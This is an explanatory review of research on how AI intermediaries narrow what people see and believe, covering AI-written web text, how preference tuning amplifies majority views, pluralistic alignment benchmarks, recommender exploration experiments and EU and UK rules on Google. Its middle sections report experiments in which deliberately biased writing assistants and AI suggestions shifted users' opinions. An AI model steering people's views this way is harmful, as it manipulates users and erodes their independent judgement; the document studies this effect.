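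In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis of the same archive, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages only in English. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, corrected for the detectors' mistakes and left out pages with very little text. These choices probably explain much of the gap, but its size also shows how uncertain such estimates are.

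Bestvater and colleagues flagged more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample give a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center.

Neither estimate measures the share of AI text in a training set, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, add books and other licensed material, and can give some sources more weight than others. Most keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI text remains. Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models generated more than 98% of the data for the later stages of training.

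Filtering out AI text could favour incumbents. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the best-connected websites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A perfect filter would therefore remove a larger share of pages from the least connected sites. Some of those pages might contain the only description of a local firm, removed because its owner had asked a chatbot to tidy it up.

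Old human text also protects only the subjects it covers. A shoemaker that opened in 2015 appears in pages that people wrote before ChatGPT, and those pages can stay in the training data indefinitely. One that opened in 2026 has no such pages, and models may have written much of the web text about it.

Generated pages can affect answers before any retraining, because chatbots also find them through search. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this loop and finds that a model's responses narrow when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. The paper also gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then writes an article about the films on its list. No AI detector would catch the model's influence on the article, because the model chose the films but wrote none of the text.

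## Whether narrower exposure harms the learning of human values

AI systems learn what people want, and what they think is right, from their choices, their words and their ratings of model answers. AI intermediaries now influence all three. Recommenders affect which items people choose between, and language models write a growing share of the web and most of the answers that raters compare.

Narrower exposure could make it harder for AI systems to learn human values. If people see fewer options, their choices and ratings contain less evidence about minority values, and none about values they might have developed after seeing something else. A system trained on that evidence would mostly reflect the majority, and people who rely on it might come to think more like it. Developers would then train the next system on even more uniform choices, words and ratings. Some parts of this argument have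 much better evidence than others.

### Options that nobody sees

A choice shows only how someone ranks the options on offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who can choose an apple or a banana but really wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Choosing the banana reveals nothing about mameys, and neither would collecting more choices between apples and bananas.

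Preference tuning has this problem because raters typically choose from at most four answers. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, raters cannot show that they would have preferred a religious one. The reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, can then only guess at that preference from the comparisons it has.

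To see how much models leave out, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. Some sets of answers ranged from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and others from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression.

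People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers were almost always secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels agreed with the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time. The leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional values.

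When a model wrote four answers to the same request, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The models could therefore write such answers but rarely did so by default.

The missing answers also affected training. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods for steering models towards particular values. All four worked poorly with an existing dataset, even though its answers came from 21 models, and did substantially better with the more varied sets. This is good evidence that the options people are offered limit what a system can learn about them, whatever the training method.

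### How 60% becomes 98%

Training can exaggerate the majority's preference even when raters see every option. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the best fit gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Preference tuning then favours answers with high rewards, and the constant $\beta$ again sets how strongly it holds the model close to its starting version. In the best solution, the odds of the two answers are

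$$\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(A)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(A)}{p_{\text{start}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the last term is the raters' odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, raised to the tenth power, which is about 58. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the tuned model gives A about 58 times as often as B, or about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B.

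Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result and report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With equal starting odds, the tuned model's share of A answers would be:

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
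| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A $\beta$ of 1 would preserve the raters' split but would also keep the model much closer to its starting version, so the model would learn less from the raters. Typicality bias among raters would add to the exaggeration, but the calculation does not depend on it.

These figures describe the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops short of it. The starting odds also matter. If the starting model gave B 58 times as often as A, the two effects would cancel out. If it never gave B, the tuned model would never give it either, however many raters might have liked it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a very lopsided starting model overrides what raters prefer, and reports finding it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

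Whether the exaggeration does harm depends on why raters disagree, which the comparisons alone don't show. If A is better and 40% of raters chose B through carelessness, the tuned model is right to give A nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this was probably random error. But if the 40% chose B because they wanted comfort from their faith, tuning has trained the model to almost never give the answer they wanted.

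### What comparisons hide

The reward model usually has no information about who made each comparison or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

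Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60%. The reward model therefore scores B highest. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But without C, the reward model would have scored A highest. The language model that writes the answers can therefore change which one wins by including an answer that nobody ranks first.

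The comparison with voting is not exact. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can give a vast range of answers and changes while developers are still collecting data.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If a mention of the grants is worth −1 to each of the 80% who are well off and +10 to each of the other 20%, its average value is +1.2. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

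Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how much people value each answer on average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the right ranking if people's differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. That is plausible when the choice is between two synonyms, but much less so when the answers concern religion or money.

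### Whether people's views follow the model

For the narrowing to reinforce itself, people also have to move towards the model's views. Experiments on writing assistants show that this can happen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people responded to a post in a simulated online discussion. Some had an assistant that researchers had set to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, they were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

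Two later experiments, published in March 2026, had more than 2,500 participants and covered issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased suggestions moved people's views almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the AI's position. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the effect. About three-quarters of people with AI help found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

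The researchers had made these assistants biased on purpose and measured opinions after a single writing task. Ordinary models may have a weaker effect on each person but reach far more people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines ordinary models by having them draft or improve social media posts on topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. LinkedIn already offers a similar feature for improving posts. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports that search summaries can affect opinions too.

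People also defer to AI on simple judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of trials where it agreed.

This influence weakens when people have a reason to distrust the system. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* finds that people adopt less of an AI system's bias when they know about its errors. Telling people the system's actual error rate, which one group learned, may be more effective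 than a general disclaimer.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that when people and AI systems influence each other, both will eventually converge on false beliefs that are hard to change, because each treats the other's view as independent evidence. For example, someone tells a chatbot an opinion, and the developer trains the next model on such conversations. The person then hears the same opinion from the new model and becomes more confident in it.

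In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone gets a new but imprecise measurement. The people also tell the AI what they believe, and the AI tells them its combined estimate. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means that the other's belief counts as much as one's own, and 0 means that it counts for nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

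$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which the influence of old opinions is multiplied each time they pass from the AI to the people and back. If it is above 1, that influence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only steadily, so early errors outweigh it. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

This seems to make lock-in almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users, but the result depends on how the AI combines their opinions. If it gives all its users together the weight of one person, then $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group.

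They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played the authority, which only summarised what the 100 had said. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

The simulated people had instructions to consult the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so some convergence was likely. Real people may also keep more variety than simulated ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and others in which groups took turns revising stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced diversity and creativity better.

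Developers may also be able to weaken the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In a simulated feedback loop with people, the models' beliefs drifted less and ended up more accurate. Three measures of drift and error fell by an average of 65% to 77% for one type of model and 79% to 91% for the other.

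The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three of the model updates they could test, which fits the idea that models trained on newer human data narrow what people say.

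But the messages show what people asked about, not necessarily what they believed. People may also have used a new version for different tasks. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

The complete loop remains a hypothesis. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet studied what happens when AI systems make people's output more uniform and are then trained on that output.

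### Values that people have not yet developed

An assistant could also hold people to their own past values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it at rate $\rho$. Its advice pulls the user towards that estimate with strength $\alpha$, while the user adapts to changing circumstances at rate $w$. If the best values for those circumstances shift at a steady speed $v$, and other influences on the user are ignored, these rules imply that the user's values trail behind by

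$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\rho}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the gap is four times as large as it would be without the assistant. If the assistant never updated its estimate, the gap would keep growing.

The model assumes that some set of values suits each situation best, which many philosophers would dispute, and its assistants are hypothetical. But it shows how a system could closely match someone's current values and still hold them back. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophical argument that some experiences change what a person cares about. Someone who has never heard religious music, for example, cannot tell a recommender that it would come to matter to them.

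### What it would mean to represent many values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment, meaning ways for an AI system to reflect people's different values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

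- A model has Overton pluralism if its answer covers all three views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that the public considers reasonable.
- It has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- It has distributional pluralism if, over many conversations, it gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

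A model that gives a 60% majority's view in 98% of its answers fails at distributional pluralism, but it doesn't necessarily hide the minority's view. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that the loss of variety after tuning mostly comes from removing poor answers and combining several views in one longer answer. If that answer explains all the main views fairly, people can still see those views even when everyone gets the same answer.

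Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested whether models' answers represent the different viewpoints people hold. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions and had them rate how well answers from eight models represented their own view. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group participants by viewpoint. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

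The models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. Together, the eight models covered only 69%, counting any viewpoint that at least one of them represented. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored lower than a model that covered only the most common viewpoint on each question, so the low coverage does not seem to be simply a result of the majority's view crowding out the others.

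The rating threshold probably makes the models look worse. Someone who supports strict gun control may not feel "mostly represented" by an answer that gives equal space to five other positions, even if it describes theirs well. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports much better coverage, averaging 85%, of the values that physicians consider in clinical decisions, but it counted a value as covered if the answer mentioned it at all.

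*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer views once a user has revealed their own belief. A person who already has a firm opinion may therefore hear less about the alternatives.

On steerable pluralism, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three models before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. The tasks included predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Tuning made the models significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On general ability tests, tuning helped more often than it hurt, so the tuned models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

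Studies of distributional pluralism do not always find narrowing. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested models on 84 political polling questions. With the more accurate of its methods, the models made ideological groups, especially liberals, look less uniform than they were.

An accurate overall distribution can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one with 80% support for a policy and the other with 20%. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. A test of whether a model represents minorities therefore has to measure their views separately, with enough people in each group for a reliable estimate.

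### Asking people directly

Developers can ask people about their values instead of inferring them from clicks and web pages. A survey of a representative sample does not depend on what a recommender showed people, and it can include those who rarely post online. Zhang and colleagues have also published 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For 44% of the choices, people explained in their own words why they made them.

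Asking people directly solves much of the problem of unseen options, if the survey offers enough options or lets people write their own answers, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. But training can still amplify the majority view. Even if a perfectly representative sample splits 60 to 40, the same training still turns the 60% into 98%. To prevent this, developers would also need to change how they combine the answers.

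Surveys cannot be fully free of AI influence either, because respondents may have formed their views partly by talking to chatbots. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that proposals to preserve or sample human data assume a baseline free of AI influence still exists. Replacing respondents with language models would make the problem worse. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* concludes that models will probably be more useful for supplementing political surveys than for replacing them.

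### Different values and moral learning

Narrower exposure does not necessarily narrow people's values. Most of the evidence that AI intermediaries narrow exposure concerns brands, films, software and websites, and seeing only Brooks shoes does not take away a runner's moral outlook. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same newspaper. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found widely different values within each country after years of recommender systems, although a single survey cannot show whether the differences have shrunk.

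More varied answers are also not always more representative. Wu and Bodhwani note that a varied set can include views that hardly anyone in the relevant population holds. If nearly everyone agrees, nearly uniform answers are accurate.

People's values may sometimes converge because they have learned something about morality. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, and few people would want a wider range of opinion on it. But opposition to slavery was once a minority view, and a system that amplified the majority's values then would have made the change harder. We can't tell from a measure of diversity alone whether people have come to agree for good reasons.

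AI can help people correct mistaken beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The 2023 writing experiment gives a reason to doubt that all such influence is learning. Some people used an assistant that produced arguments for social media, others used one that produced arguments against it, and each group's views shifted in the direction of those arguments. The two groups cannot both have moved closer to the right answer. Users of a popular chatbot usually can't be compared with a second group using a version with the opposite leaning, so it is much harder to tell whether they have learned something or adopted the view in the model's output.

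## What can widen exposure and what it costs

Changing one part of a working system can show whether AI intermediaries always narrow what people see or only some designs do. If exposure widens while an AI system still selects what people see, the old design caused at least some of the narrowing. Companies have published many such experiments on recommenders, but seemingly far fewer on generative answers. The experiments also help show who is worse off when exposure widens. Incumbents usually lose the attention that newcomers gain, and users may see things they like less while the system learns.

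### Giving rare clicks more weight

A recommender's training data contain few clicks on items it rarely showed. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this bias by giving a click more weight the less likely the system was to show the item. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied the method to recommenders, and its version substantially outperformed methods that did not correct for the bias.

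Suppose a site shows one of two songs, picked at random, on each of 10,000 visits. It shows the incumbent on 99% of visits and records 1,980 clicks, and shows the newcomer on 1% of visits and records 30 clicks. Dividing each total by the song's chance of appearing gives 1,980/0.99 = 2,000 for the incumbent and 30/0.01 = 3,000 for the newcomer, so each click on the newcomer counts 100 times. The newcomer correctly ranks ahead, because 30% of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 20% for the incumbent.

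Developers can use the same weights when they train a model to predict ratings. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the formula, in which $\delta_{u,i}$ is the model's error on user $u$'s rating of item $i$ and $p_{u,i}$ is the chance that this rating is in the data:

$$\text{estimated error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{p_{u,i}}$$

$N$ is the number of possible pairs of users and items, and $D$ is the set of pairs with a recorded rating. A rating with a 1% chance of being recorded counts 100 times if it is recorded and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is right on average if the developers know each rating's chance of being recorded and none of those chances is zero.

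The weighted estimate can still be far off in any one dataset. With only 100 showings, luck would typically move the newcomer's 30 clicks up or down by four or five, which becomes an error of about 460 after weighting. The incumbent's typical error is only about 40. If the site had shown the newcomer just ten times, each click would count 1,000 times and the typical error would be about 1,450. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) mentions later methods that try to reduce this noise and handle sparse data.

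Developers can also cap the weights, but that brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 20, the newcomer's 30 clicks would count as 600, and the incumbent would win again.

Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, tried inverse propensity weighting for YouTube Music's homepage. Training was unstable even with capped weights, so they never tested the method on listeners. They had used the predicted chance of a click instead of the chance that the app would show an item, which may have contributed to the instability.

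### Showing new items in order to learn about them

No weighting can help an item that nobody sees. Exploration means deliberately showing items the system knows little about. One common method adds a bonus to an item's score that shrinks as more people see it. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give a version that Pinterest uses:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta\times\text{times shown}}}$$

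Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks. In the earlier example, a newcomer that nine out of ten users liked scored 0.58 and lost to an incumbent with 0.70. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the newcomer gets a bonus of 0.21 and the incumbent 0.01, so the newcomer leads 0.79 to 0.71.

If 90% of people really like the newcomer, it stays ahead and later users benefit. If only half of the next users like it, it falls behind again after about 20 of them. Ten of those 20 like it, whereas about 14 would have liked the incumbent, so the test results in about four fewer good recommendations.

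Ordinary experiments miss much of the benefit of exploration because both groups of users share one catalogue, so if exploration in one group turns an unknown video into a hit, the other group sees it too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoided this on a very large short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. In one group, some slots were reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had received a set number of positive interactions, and only interactions after that point counted as success.

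With exploration, 48% more videos reached 10,000 positive interactions within three months, 51% more reached a million, and 54% more reached ten million. Exploration therefore gave more newcomers a chance to become hits, but success among the videos that passed 10,000 was about as uneven as before. The gap between the groups with and without exploration also grew over time, because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience.

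Dividing the catalogue also has a drawback. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports that viewers who could see only a small fraction of creators opened 1.2% fewer stories from the pool of new and little-known posts and finished 19% fewer.

### Whether users gain from exploration

To test whether users benefit from a larger pool of successful videos, Su and colleagues removed a random part of the catalogue for some users. They used a model that predicts survey answers to estimate the number of satisfied daily users. That number fell more when they removed more videos, and the loss grew over the four weeks of the test. They infer that adding successful videos would raise the number. But random removal also takes away established favourites, so the test does not isolate the value of new videos.

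More direct evidence comes from a six-week test in which Su and colleagues randomly varied videos' scores, with larger changes for videos the system was less sure about. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and each user responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Exploration therefore does not always make the experience worse, even in the short run. Su and colleagues note that people like new videos on this kind of service, so the result may not apply to a shop that sells household goods.

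Pinterest's experiment compared two groups with catalogues of equal size. One group saw only content from before the experiment began. The other also saw new content, but Gudmundsson and colleagues randomly removed the same amount of content from its catalogue. In 2025, new content raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%, about five times the gain for other sessions in North America. This shows that users valued new content, though some of it might have reached them without deliberate exploration.

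The overall gain from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. The number of successful content providers, meaning those whose share of engagement passed a threshold, rose by 99%. Gudmundsson and colleagues credit their exploration system for these increases, but the content itself may also have changed between the two years.

### Six changes to one music app

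The clearest evidence that design matters comes from YouTube Music, where Ranganathan and colleagues tested six changes against the same unchanged homepage. Each test ran for two weeks and reached millions of listeners a day. In the table, a dash means the difference could be due to chance.

| Change | Engagement with releases under a week old | Engagement with music new to the listener | Artist diversity | Homepage engagement |
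|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for new releases | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Spreading the list across release dates | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| More training weight on recent days | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
| Removing the estimated effect of position | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
| Higher scores for uncertain items | +3.30% | – | −0.95% | – |
| More training weight on uncertain items | – | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |

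The simplest change, a higher score for new releases, stopped working within days. The app showed new releases much more often at first, but many listeners did not click on them. The model then learned from those missing clicks, and other parts of the app ranked items lower when listeners kept ignoring them. A rule added to a recommender may therefore fail if the feedback loop stays the same.

Removing the effect of position reduced popularity bias the most. During training, the model estimated how much an item's place on the page contributed to its clicks, and the app then ranked items without that contribution. The most popular 1% of items lost impressions, while the least-shown fifth gained 9.2%. Homepage engagement did not measurably fall, so the wider range apparently did little harm to listeners as a group. The platform had to retune other parts of the app because the predicted scores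 had changed.

However, the change hurt new releases. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that new songs by popular artists had benefited from the bias it removed. Helping obscure music and helping new music are therefore different aims, and a platform can achieve one while setting back the other.

Raising the scores of uncertain items helped new releases most, but it is unclear how much of this came from exploration. Engagement with releases under a week old also rose by 1.87% when the model estimated uncertainty but the ranking ignored those estimates, and the researchers can't fully explain why. The two-week test was also too short to show whether listeners' tastes would broaden.

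### Guaranteeing providers a share of attention

A platform can also decide how much attention each provider should get and reorder its recommendations accordingly. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) defines the exposure of provider $s$ as

$$e_s = \sum_{u}\sum_{v \in V_s}\pi(v \mid L_u)$$

where $V_s$ is the set of the provider's items and $\pi(v \mid L_u)$ is the exposure that item $v$ gets in user $u$'s list. For example, an item might get 1 for first place, less for lower places and 0 if it does not appear.

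Suppose an incumbent has a 10% chance of a click on each of 1,000 visits and a newcomer has 8%. A system that always shows the incumbent gets 100 clicks on average. If it has to show the newcomer on 300 visits chosen at random, it gets 70 + 24 = 94. If it can choose 300 visits where the newcomer's chance is 9.5% and the incumbent's is still 10%, it gets 70 + 28.5 = 98.5. Better personalisation therefore reduces what the platform and its users lose when the newcomer is guaranteed a share of visits. The incumbent loses 30% of its exposure either way. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) points out that a platform's total exposure is relatively fixed.

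How much exposure each provider should get is a value judgement. Equal exposure for every provider would help small record labels, but a large label could split itself into ten to get more exposure. Exposure in proportion to past sales would preserve the incumbents' lead.

Reported losses from fair re-ranking are often estimates. *FARE* (2026) compares a method for reordering financial content with alternatives, including a hard quota that moves items to the end of the list once they exceed their share. No user saw the reordered lists, so a model estimated the lost clicks. If that model underestimates how often users would click on newcomers, it will overestimate the clicks lost by showing them.

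In a real test, YouTube Music's attempt to spread its list across release dates reduced the diversity of artists, because the new rule weakened the existing rules that kept artists varied.

### Widening an AI answer

Asking a language model for several different answers can widen the range considerably, so the narrow default is partly a result of design. Other measures have done less. Describing the buyer to the model only slightly weakened the advantage of popular brands, and rewriting a product page in a different style hardly helped. Using models from several companies also has limits, because they often leave out the same things.

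These tests measured what the models produced, so they do not show whether people notice or use a wider range. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues comes closest to showing this, because participants chose from a range of answers. Their choices suggest that many people want something other than the default, but not that each person wants to read four answers.

A system could meet that demand by giving different people different answers, which would add no reading time. But each person might then see fewer opposing views, as already happens when users reveal their opinions to a chatbot. A single longer answer would keep those views visible but take more time to read.

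Adding more links would probably change little, since people rarely click on the ones already there. More sources could still matter if the model used them to add different claims to its answer. When an agent shops for someone, a longer list of options can leave the buyer worse off, as it did in Microsoft's simulated market.

A company could measure the benefit to users by randomly giving some of them answers with more options and recording what they later read or buy. It could also ask them whether the extra options were worth the time.

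### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some control over recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling.

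A version without profiling may not widen exposure. It could be a chronological feed or a list of bestsellers, and a bestseller list can concentrate attention more than personal recommendations do, as on Spotify. The Act comes closest to addressing diversity in Article 34, which requires very large services to assess risks to fundamental rights, including media pluralism. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, but neither article sets a minimum range of sources.

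Britain has more specific rules for Google. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for its conduct. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google must also credit sources clearly, provide a clear way to reach them and tell publishers how users engage with their content in AI features. This engagement data could provide some of the missing evidence on whether people use the sources in AI answers.

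Google bears much of the cost of building the controls. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the CMA thought this burden was unlikely to be high because Google had already begun developing similar controls. If the large news outlets that already block Gemini also use the controls to leave AI Overviews, smaller websites may get more citations, but readers will get answers without those outlets' reporting.

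The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, also covers AI answers. It requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, gives relevance and quality as examples. Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, and must generally judge its own content by the same criteria as other companies' content. New search features can be exempt from that last duty for up to six months.

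Google must also give at least 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can act on. If at least 50 publishers report problems with a major change within 30 business days, Google must notify the CMA. A small website cannot use this process merely to complain that a change moved a larger rival above it.

None of these duties requires a variety of sources. Google could comply while ranking the same few excellent websites first every time, and the simulations based on the Music Lab showed that ranking by quality can concentrate attention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) instead criticised the drafts for not addressing the causes of Google's market power.

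The EU has not yet decided whether Google's use of publishers' content in AI answers is legal. In December 2025, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether Google uses this content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Google Search (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked publishers in July whether they would use an opt-out that Google had proposed.

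Five French publisher groups also filed a complaint in October, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). They say AI features are likely to replace visits to their websites, but they have not published the complaint or any traffic figures.

In a separate case under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission found in July that Google Search ranks Google's own services, such as flight and shopping comparison, more favourably than those of other companies (*Commission Implementing Decision*, 2026). The finding does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

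Both EU cases are about how Google treats other businesses. A ruling that made Google pay for content would move some of the cost of AI answers from publishers to Google, but it might not widen the range of sources. If Google signed deals mainly with the largest publishers, small ones could get neither payments nor citations.
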